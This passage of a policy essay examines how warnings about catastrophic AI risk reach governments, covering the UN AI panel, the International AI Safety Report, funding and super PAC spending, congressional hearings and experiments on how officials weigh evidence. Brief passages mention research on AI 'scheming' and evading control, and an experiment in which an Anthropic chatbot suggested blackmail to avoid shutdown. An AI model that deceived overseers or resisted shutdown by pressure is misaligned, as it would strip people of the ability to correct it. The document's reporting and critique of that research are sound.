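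Each of these statements is defensible on its own. Bengio's even follows from the report in a weak sense, because nobody can guarantee that a powerful technology will never cause a catastrophe. But a minister who heard only the last version would think that 40 scientists had agreed on more than they had.

Other readers took a different message from the same report. The Indian Express wrote mostly about the concentration of computing power, of which the United States has about 75% and China 15%, and what that means for India. A broad report gives every government something it can use, which probably helps its legitimacy, but it also lets each government ignore the rest.

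### How governments received the two bodies

The United States objected to the UN panel before the panel had written anything. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and described the selection of its members as "non-transparent", the Associated Press reported. Two of the panel's 40 members are American. China and Russia voted in favour, as did US allies in Europe and Asia. Ukraine abstained because one member, Andrei Neznamov, is Russian. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote, according to the UN record of the meeting.

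These exchanges took place before the panel had any findings. The governments that objected to it objected to who had set it up, how it had chosen its members, or one particular member.

A vote in November showed the same thing. Russia proposed a resolution supporting the work of the panel and of the UN's yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported. European governments had voted for the panel in February, but the European Union joined the United States in objecting to this text. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia's deputy envoy told a Russian agency that AI should not be the monopoly of a few states or companies, the state broadcaster Vesti reported. The draft covered more than the panel, so the Europeans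 may have disliked other parts of it. Still, it received 79 votes, compared with 117 for the panel in February, and the most obvious difference was the sponsor.

China has backed the UN's role throughout. Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that Beijing published a plan in October for UN-centred AI rules, and that it appeals to the 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that have had no part in seven leading AI governance initiatives.

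The Safety Report did not need a vote, but it also lost American support. The United States had nominated an adviser for the 2025 edition, which was completed while Joe Biden was president. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the new edition, though China, Britain and the European Union had backed it. The report had kept the same chairman and method, but Donald Trump had succeeded Biden as president.

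Neither body has had much effect on the law. European legislators finished the AI Act in the spring of 2024, before either had published a full report. The link in Europe was Bengio himself, who worked on the code of practice. In California, the experts who advised Governor Newsom before SB 53 cited the 2025 Safety Report in their own report. In Britain, Burnham cited the government's own institute in November 2026 but neither panel. The UN resolution endorses the panel as a body but does not commit anyone to its conclusions.

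These few cases suggest that governments prefer advice they have commissioned themselves, as Mitchell and colleagues would expect. But the cases are weak evidence about the UN panel, which is less than a year old. The climate treaty came two years after the IPCC's first report. The UN panel's next annual report will go to a second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the panel's website.

### A panel run by researchers

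If a panel's authority suffers because governments appointed it, one remedy is to leave them out. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, to take on the job instead. He thinks the Safety Report already gathers evidence well, but shortly before the UN panel was created, he found no process for working out what researchers agree on.

The case is based on the conference's standing among researchers. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and no other meeting brings together so many branches of the field. Bommasani contrasts the conference with the AI summits, where the American message depends on who won the last election. At the 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of threats to humanity as a whole, and at the 2025 summit, her successor, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

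He would start inexpensively, with a working group that meets all year, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after. He would also start with narrow questions. The AI Act requires developers to test models by methods that reflect the "state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed on what that is. Biden's executive order and the AI Act both identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, but researchers disagree about whether this is a good proxy for risk. Specialists could perhaps settle these questions, which ministers can't.

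Bommasani answers two objections. Some colleagues say that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and he replies that it already publishes papers on policy and lends them credibility. Others say that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about which risks matter can still agree on how to measure them.

A consensus of conference-goers is plausibly a good guide to the choice of tests, but much less so to loss of control. Most respondents in Field's survey couldn't explain instrumental convergence, so such a consensus might mainly reflect the views of people who have never studied the argument. Expertise in building models only partly overlaps with expertise in their dangers. A working group of specialists would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose its members.

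The objection about who chooses therefore applies to NeurIPS as well. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have an obvious interest in the rules, but thinks it can manage the conflict as it does in peer review. He also admits that some researchers have trouble getting visas to attend. He is not a detached judge of panels, since he helped write both the 2025 Safety Report and the advice to Newsom. A NeurIPS panel might satisfy an American official who distrusts the UN, but a government that voted for the UN panel because its region has seats there would have little reason to defer to one run by NeurIPS.

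This difficulty affects his proposal for surveys least. If the organisers polled researchers before and after a public debate on loss of control, and reported separately the answers of those who work on the subject, officials would learn how many experts hold each view and whether the other side's arguments had changed any minds.

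## Studies of networks, money and access

AI companies help fund NeurIPS. Together with their founders and a few philanthropists, they also fund election campaigns, groups that lobby about AI risk and much of the research on it. Scholars and reporters have tried to map who makes claims about catastrophic risk, who pays, and who gets a hearing.

### Who produces the claims

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". These groups include effective altruists, people who study existential risk, and longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is a moral priority. The team looked for evidence in web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

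Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on forums and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. The student then works on language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Eventually the student notices that the community that shaped these choices is also influencing journalists and policymakers.

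The study explains how the AI safety community recruits and holds together, but not whether its claims are true. Most research fields train newcomers and award prizes, and the team chose not to study the rival AI ethics community in depth, so readers can't tell which of these habits are peculiar to AI safety. The team also uses "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas, who would ask whether members would withdraw from the debate if their causal beliefs proved wrong.

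Roytburg and Miller compared the AI safety and ethics research communities in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They use "ethics" to mean work on present harms such as biased software, and "safety" to mean work on keeping powerful systems under control. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out the 6,442 that concerned either subject. They scored each author by the share of safety terms among the keywords in that author's papers. They then linked coauthors in a network, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

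By their count, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of researchers from different fields were within five co-author links of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

The fields are separate, but less sharply than the headline figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But that share was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of it comes from a few people writing a great many papers. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears, so the real gap could be wider.

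Roytburg and Miller also say that each community gives policymakers an incomplete picture. They have no data on policymakers, and one of their examples, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, does discuss bias. Still, an official who consults people in one network is unlikely to come across people in the other by chance. Sunak's advisers in 2023 came largely from the safety side, and critics from the ethics side complained that nobody had listened to them.

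Researchers who depend on one another can also share mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety researchers left universities for companies and non-profits, and often post results online because peer review takes months. Their colleagues, friends and partners may work for the funder, the company or the organisation that tests the company's models. One group of critics compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims, with research from fifty years ago on whether apes could learn language. They say that in both fields a small set of researchers who already expected a result tended to read too much into what they saw. The critics take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments.

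*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines the arguments themselves, using one text from each of three camps: a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation devoted to extinction risk from AI; a manifesto for faster technology by the investor Marc Andreessen; and a text by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms. The paper looks at what future each text describes, who wins and loses, what part science plays, and how far people can still change course.

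Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their remedies. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for superintelligence, Andreessen wants markets free of regulators, and DAIR wants affected communities to be able to refuse a technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev think such stories narrow the options officials consider. They see the same thinking in Biden's executive order, which treated more computing power as a sign of more danger.

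The choice of texts made this result likely, since people write manifestos to argue for a single remedy. A conditional warning isn't fatalism either. Molina and Rowland correctly warned that CFCs would cause harm unless people stopped releasing them. A broader study, which Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, examined 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act and found that different groups of respondents framed their concerns about AI in distinct and often conflicting ways. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or something else.

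### Philanthropic money

Donors are one possible route. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer reports that it has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. A close-knit group of like-minded donors also pays for training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors and whose applications rose about twentyfold in three years. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so at least in this case the money didn't prevent criticism.

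Some of this spending was aimed at governments from the start. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on groups that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. People from these groups found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Haas stressed the influence of such posts but wrote less about who paid for the experts' training.

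The closure of Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offers an imperfect test of how much the money mattered. The cryptocurrency billionaire committed large sums to these causes through the fund in 2022, but it closed when his company went bankrupt that November. Officials' interest rose sharply in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, when it should have faded if they listened mainly because of donors. The test is imperfect because other donors kept giving and earlier grants had already paid to train people whom ministers could call.

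Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are the movement's most influential donors, and both were early investors in Anthropic. They would gain from rules that suited Anthropic better than its rivals, but they would presumably lose from the pause that many in the movement want.

### Campaign money

Campaign spending is the best-documented money in AI policy because American campaign committees must report it to the Federal Election Commission. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms.

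Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal rules that override state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists the group's largest named donors as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million in 2025. Public First set up a rival network to support stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

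The first two rows of the table below come from CNBC's count of the filings, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. That count combines Public First with other groups that want stricter rules. The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and cover only the two main networks.

| | For lighter federal rules | For stricter rules |
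|---|---|---|
| Primaries, to 20 October | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election, to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Whole campaign | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by Public First's own figures |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Much of the primary money was spent for or against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First's network spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost by 39% to 35%, though nobody can say how he would have done if neither group had spent anything.

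Leading the Future won, but it lost a second planned gift of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees protested. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Observers attributed the low share to public anger about data centres and jobs.

The win records are weak evidence of persuasion, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of the candidates it backed also proved to be unreliable allies. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". Two industry-backed committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing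 Graham, who lost*.

Even so, the money could have helped block legislation. A bill must pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature, so a donor who wants no law needs only a few well-placed allies. NDTV Profit makes this point about access to lawmakers. If this works, the bill never comes to a vote, which wouldn't appear in campaign records.

The records are also incomplete. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network's non-profit arm can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

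### Who gets a hearing

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six Senate hearings on AI oversight that Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She listed the 21 witnesses by background, then analysed 15 hours of testimony for stories about technology and government. She concludes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and that participants used these stories to present some kinds of regulation as sensible and others as "everything from infeasible to anti-American".

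Leach's count depends on who is treated as representing the industry. Two of the three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing, Bengio and Russell, were academics, and they asked for tougher rules than most companies wanted. Another hearing was devoted to insiders' perspectives, but a former employee who criticises a company does not represent it. Leach also writes from the firm view that AI models copy and never learn, which many of the witnesses would reject.

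Most of those present at Chuck Schumer's first private forum on AI, in September 2023, were chief executives of technology companies, according to the Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*. All of them raised their hands when Schumer asked whether government should help to regulate AI. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher on the guest list, had complained beforehand of a "severe underrepresentation of civil society, academia and advocacy groups", according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*.

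The effect of this access is harder to determine. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, analyzed testimony from 28 hearings in 2023 using a topic model, which is software that sorts text by theme. Its *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) reports that Congress began the year discussing a new federal agency and ended it discussing separate rules for each sector. The shift is not clearly a success for industry, because Sam Altman had himself asked senators for such an agency in May.

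Witness lists also reflect which party controls the committee. When Republicans ran the House in May 2025, one subcommittee called speakers from the US Chamber of Commerce and the free-market R Street Institute to warn against copying Europe's AI Act. The Democrats' witness defended state laws, according to R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*. A chairman who already opposes regulation invites people who agree with him, so a researcher who counts witnesses may wrongly conclude that they influenced his opinion.

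Meetings in Brussels were even more one-sided. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission staff held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Google alone had ten. Yet that December, European negotiators agreed on binding duties for the makers of general-purpose models, though the companies may have softened those duties.

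Citations are another possible measure of influence, but a poor one. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) examines Overton, a database that tracks policy documents from 2,534 sources. Governments produced 85.7% of the documents, but these had the fewest scholarly references on average, mainly because most cite no research. Only 7.4% cite another policy document. Research may still have strongly influenced an AI bill that cites none, as Weiss's account of slow influence suggests.

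Records of access, such as calendars and donor lists, show who had the chance to persuade an official. To show that a meeting persuaded the official, a researcher would also need to know what the official thought beforehand and what the official would have done without the meeting. Public statements and early drafts can sometimes show what the official thought. Estimating what the official would have done takes a comparison group, which these records don't contain and ControlAI's campaign also lacked.

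### Extinction as an industry strategy

Some critics think the warnings themselves were a form of lobbying. In early 2023, European legislators were working on discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms, and laws against these would soon cost AI companies money. In the best version of this charge, Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction drew attention away from such harms, and that executives would not have needed to agree on this in secret, because each could see that the message worked and repeat it.

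Kayser-Bril also points out that Elon Musk and other executives signed the pause letter but didn't pause. He says Musk had used such a diversion before, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a high-speed railway in California. Transformer describes a further step in the argument, in which company leaders say the technology could be catastrophic, then say they must build it quickly, before someone less careful does.

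Companies can exploit the fear of advanced AI, but it did not begin as their marketing. Tech Policy Press traces the fear to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was writing about it more than a decade before OpenAI existed.

The companies' conduct is better evidence, and it suggests that talk of extinction does not help the whole industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Donald Trump call people who spread such talk "doomers". The first big target of one super PAC, Leading the Future, was a legislator who had written a safety law. An anonymous former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.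 He is only one source, but a company that wanted to frighten legislators would do the opposite. Many of those who warn of extinction also want a pause or a ban, which would hurt AI companies more than any rule on bias.

A narrower charge that the warnings help one company is harder to dismiss. The super PACs say that safety advocates promote rules that would favour Anthropic, and Anthropic does fund groups that want such rules. But its founders pledged from the start to be more cautious than their rivals, so belief and self-interest would lead the company to act in much the same way. The two motives would conflict over a rule that Anthropic thought necessary but that would hurt it more than its competitors.

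Daniel Kokotajlo denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too slow to propose anything that would hurt them much. This kind of influence can occur without anyone planning it, if people want to keep their friends and protect their job prospects.

### Research or direct persuasion

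Advocates also disagree about what their side should fund. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates worked on AI governance in the United States. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, founded a research group to show policymakers how AI can evade control. By the spring of 2026, he thought there was plenty of such research but too few people to explain it.

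The head of a French think tank that briefs ministries and international bodies made a fuller case that summer. On this account, most officials haven't rejected the argument about loss of control; they just haven't been presented with it. One meeting rarely changes a mind, so several organisations should make the same point to the same officials, but funders see this repetition as wasteful. Advocates also censor themselves. About ten groups, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" on AI, once responded jointly to an international consultation without naming any specific risk, because they feared that officials would stop reading.

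The think tank also searched 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. Around 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% discussed extinction. The search matched only exact phrases, so it may have missed some mentions. The director admits to having a stake in the conclusion, since the think tank does the kind of work that would get more money.

Opponents answer that clumsy outreach can make AI safety a partisan issue or commit governments to a bad rule, and that groups known for campaigning are no longer seen as neutral experts. Others would wait for an incident to persuade policymakers. The director replies that an incident convinces only people who already know what it would mean. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this, since Congress responded fastest where members had a draft ready. But the break-in also got more attention in weeks than briefings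 had in years.

The value of briefing more ministers on loss of control depends on how good the existing research is. Briefing every minister who hasn't heard the case would be worthwhile if it is already strong, but if the critics who compare this research to the ape language experiments are right, more briefings would spread the claim faster than anyone could check it.

Taking the message to the public adds a temptation to exaggerate. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's anger into political action. Some groups now pay popular video makers to reach the public. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, got very few views for a video about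 an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then found another detail deep in the company's paper, changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and got 10 million views.

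## Experiments and surveys with officials

Calendars and donor lists lack a comparison group, but an experiment can provide one. Some economists and political scientists have randomly chosen which officials see research and compared them with officials who don't. Their experiments covered tax letters, school programmes and outsourcing rather than AI, but they directly test how strongly evidence influences officials.

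### Telling mayors what works

In late 2016 Brazil's incoming mayors attended a training convention in Brasília. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,818 of them, from towns of 5,000 to 100,000 people. The researchers invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. An instructor showed the mayors a template for a letter reminding residents to pay their taxes and presented the results of trials of such letters. In one trial, in Peru, a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10%, and one adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%.

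Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls. They reached a mayor or a tax official in 81% of the towns. In the uninvited group, 32% of towns sent some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Mayors who chose to attend may already have been keener on collecting taxes, so the researchers used the random invitations to isolate the session's effect.

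Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitations changed policy in roughly 4 in 100 towns. The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 5.3 points makes the data compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 21 points.

Hjort and colleagues think the research findings persuaded mayors to adopt the reminder letters. Long after the session, mayors who had attended and their tax officials still guessed the effect of reminders more accurately than the others did. The session had no effect on the towns' use of electronic procurement, which it hadn't covered. Mayors who could not run again were about as likely to attend and to adopt the letters as those who could, so the hope of re-election can't be the whole explanation. But some mayors may just have learned that reminder letters exist. The researchers also accept that a recommendation from the same organisers, without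 any evidence, might have worked as well. In that case the mayors would have been responding to the standing of the organisers, Brazil's confederation of municipalities and researchers from well-known universities.

The team chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not politically sensitive. The experiment therefore shows how evidence can affect officials' decisions when almost nothing prevents them from acting on it.

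### How far officials change their minds

The same team ran a second experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They then learned the location and sample size of one of four real studies, and could bid for its result with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they bid the equivalent of about $36. Officials who saw a result moved their guess about a third of the way towards it. Around a quarter didn't change their guess at all, although rounding may have hidden some small changes.

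The officials gave larger studies more weight, but the difference was much smaller than probability theory implies it should be. Suppose an official moves a share π of the way from her own guess to a study's finding. Under simple assumptions, the ratio π/(1 − π) should be proportional to the study's size. The Colombian study was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, but the officials' ratio for it was only 1.8 times as high. For the two American studies, the sizes differed by a factor of 37.9 and the ratios by a factor of 5.4. The calculation can't show whether officials trusted the large studies too little or the small ones too much.

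Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at how people treat uncertain results. They recruited 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid-agency staff or researchers. Participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results that were better or worse than they had expected, with wide margins of error, narrow ones or none, and gave their probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville described each change of mind with a formula:

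new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

If people follow probability theory, *k* depends on how uncertain they were and how uncertain the study is:

*k* = own variance ÷ (own variance + study variance)

An official who is as unsure of her own estimate as she is of the study's should move her estimate halfway towards the study's result. If the study's variance is three times hers, she should move it a quarter of the way.

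Participants moved further when the news was good, which raised *k* by 0.17 in one analysis. Under a stricter rule about which answers to include, the effect was less than half as large and could have been chance. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to margins of error, though the evidence was weaker still. *k* is a noisy measure, since nearly half the answers implied that someone had moved away from the study's result or past it. Vivalt and Coville simulated how both biases would affect a typical participant who saw six studies. That person would expect a gain of 4.5 points in enrolment, compared with 4.1 for an unbiased person, and would be too confident, with a 95% interval 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

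Policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than researchers did and were more certain of their expectations, although they knew less about the programmes. But they were not significantly more biased than the researchers or the members of the public whom Vivalt and Coville recruited online. The groups probably disagreed at first because they had seen different evidence, not because they reasoned differently about it.

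Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found no evidence that officials gave more weight to good news or to findings that confirmed their views, though their estimates for large studies were rough.’Officials in both experiments responded to evidence. Vivalt and Coville found that people handled uncertainty better when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. When participants divided money between real programmes, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice, they gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers if the evidence for those transfers had wide margins of error.

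### Evidence that politicians don't want

Danish councillors have firm views on whether public bodies or private firms should run local services. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) tested how those views affect the way councillors read figures. In November 2014 they wrote to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 answered. Three questions measured how strongly each councillor favoured public provision. Later in the survey, the councillors saw made-up figures on the performance of two suppliers and had to say which had done better. The figures took some effort to read, but only one answer was correct.

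Baekgaard and colleagues asked councillors to interpret figures on two suppliers. Some councillors saw the suppliers labelled A and B, while others saw them labelled public and private. They found strong evidence that the labels affected who got the answer right. Councillors tended to misread the figures when the correct answer went against their politics.

The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome the influence of councillors' prior views, since earlier work suggested that people change their minds once the facts against their views become overwhelming. They tested this by varying how much information councillors received while keeping the gap between the suppliers the same. When councillors received more information, their prior views influenced their answers more. A survey of 1,006 Danish citizens produced largely similar patterns.

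Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the team, remain fairly optimistic. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that evidence eventually shifts political attitudes because few politicians can stay credible while denying clear facts for years. A single survey can't test that claim, but it would fit Weiss's account of slow influence and Parson's account of the ozone case.

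The Danish and Brazilian results are compatible if politicians' response to evidence depends on the subject. The Danish left and right disagree about outsourcing, whereas a Brazilian mayor's party is probably a poor guide to his views on programmes for small children. The Danes also had to work out an answer from several numbers, while the Brazilians received only one, and more figures may give motivated readers more to misread. AI risk was only partly partisan in Washington by late 2026, but if it becomes as partisan as outsourcing, a 300-page report could persuade fewer politicians than a short one.

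### What cities do with their own trials

An official can believe a finding and still not use it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examined 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials from 2015 to 2019 with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to how governments communicate with people. DellaVigna and colleagues later asked the 67 city departments responsible for the trials which ideas they had kept.

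The cities had adopted 27% of the ideas tested in the trials, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which ones. Collins (2024) points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25% of the ideas whose measured effect was negative, close to the overall rate. The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a communication the city already sent, such as a letter, or had required a new one.

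DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to inertia. Staff who send a letter every year will send the improved version next year without a new decision, while someone has to take on a new letter. Tight budgets are probably not the full explanation, because the pattern also held for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. The researchers also asked experts and practitioners to predict the results, and both groups expected cities to follow the evidence more closely than they did.

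Nobody assigned ideas at random to old and new letters, so this part of the work was not an experiment, and the two kinds of trial may have differed in other ways. Still, these cities had volunteered to test their own policies, so they should have been more willing than most to act on the results.

Lawmakers have treated AI similarly. European negotiators and British ministers both turned to bills already under way. An assessment of any strength seems more likely to gain acceptance when a government already has a bill, a testing programme or a list of national risks to add it to.

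### Does it matter who is speaking?

None of these studies varied who provided the information. Every mayor who attended the Brazilian session heard the same kind of presentation from the same organisers, and the Danish labels changed what the figures were about but not who supplied them. Hjort and colleagues list the credibility of different sources as a question for later research, and suggest that officials might respond differently to a think tank, an academic or a newspaper.

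The experiments therefore can't show whether Hinton's Nobel Prize makes his argument more persuasive to policymakers. A researcher could test this by sending legislators versions of a two-page briefing on loss of control, each with a randomly assigned signatory, such as a Nobel laureate, a government institute, an AI company or an unknown researcher. Half the briefings could contain strong evidence and half weak evidence. The researcher could then compare the effects of the name and the content by counting how many legislators agreed to a meeting and tracking what they said publicly in the following months. If weak briefings with a famous name did better than strong ones with an unknown name, the signatory's standing would have mattered more than the evidence.

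### Why the results may not carry over to AI

All of this research concerned policies with measured or measurable effects. An instructor could tell a mayor that reminders had worked in Peru, but no similar record exists for AI catastrophe. In Vivalt and Coville's formula, the weight an official should give to a study depends on the study's variance. Hinton's 10–20% estimate has no variance, so the formula can't determine how much weight officials should give it.

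The decisions also differ in what a government stands to lose. A town that sends reminder letters may collect more tax and can stop if they fail, whereas a government that halts the training of advanced models gives up income and perhaps a military lead, and will not learn whether it prevented anything. A Brazilian mayor, once persuaded, has considerable power to adopt a policy, while a persuaded member of Congress still needs the votes of several hundred colleagues and a president's signature.

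The people who took part were not typical officials either, and few of them resembled the national politicians who would decide on AI.

| Study | Who could take part | Who did | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues, tax letters | Mayors of smaller towns who were going to the convention | 38% of those invited attended; 81% of towns answered the later survey | Interested in training; younger mayors and graduates were more likely to attend |
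| Vivalt and Coville | Workshop participants and staff at two development banks | About a third of those eligible at workshops, 10% of those emailed afterwards | Already interested in evaluating programmes |
| Baekgaard and colleagues | All Danish city councillors | 39% | Left-wing parties slightly over-represented; few full-time politicians |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Cities that had run trials with the nudge unit | 67 departments in 30 cities | Already willing to test policies |

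Some questions about AI do resemble those in the experiments. The UK AI Security Institute can count how often a model completes a cyberattack or writes a usable laboratory protocol, and these counts have sample sizes. If Vivalt and Coville are right, ministers would judge the results better if the institute told them "the model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts" than if it gave them a percentage with a margin of error. Estimating a probability of catastrophe from those counts still requires argument, and none of the experiments tested how officials judge arguments.

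### Interviews about catastrophe

Officials can also explain why some warnings get further than others. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews, held between late 2019 and 2020, with 16 people whose work covered AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well existing arrangements dealt with them, what stood in the way of better arrangements, and what part the public and other interested groups should play.

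Most doubted that governments could cope. One, who had written AI policy, was unsure what anyone would do in a major international crisis involving AI. Several thought that only a disaster would bring improvement. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 arrived, a senior expert who had advised governments feared that the world would see the need to prepare for pandemics only when it was too late, as the United States had with terrorism.

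They mostly talked about incentives and time, and few blamed disbelief. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who can think only about the next thing. Another said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because money goes to emergencies. Nathan and Hyams draw a parallel with climate change, where senior officials have long accepted the science without acting decisively on it. If AI is similar, a minister persuaded that the danger is real might endorse the experts' assessment but would not necessarily take binding action.

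The interviewees also disagreed about vocabulary. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and sounds "too far out", and preferred "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that within three to five years he could mention existential risk to a four-star general and "not be looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper". His hope was fulfilled in about that time, at least in Britain, where Sunak quoted the extinction statement in 2023. But the parliamentary staff who doubted ControlAI's campaign about a year later evidently still shared the first interviewee's view.

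Several interviewees mentioned the influence of speeches and articles by eminent policy figures. Nathan and Hyams give the example of a 2018 article about AI in *The Atlantic* by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. Kissinger was not a computer scientist, but he had the kind of reputation that matters to diplomats and generals, who may be better placed to judge a statesman than a specialist in neural networks.

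An aide's belief in an assessment may be enough for institutional adoption, even when the elected politician has barely noticed the issue. One interviewee, who works to influence legislators, had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that the government should take certain catastrophic risks more seriously. The member neither understood the issue nor cared about it, but the aide changed a few words in a directive, and a significant sum went to ethics research on the subject.

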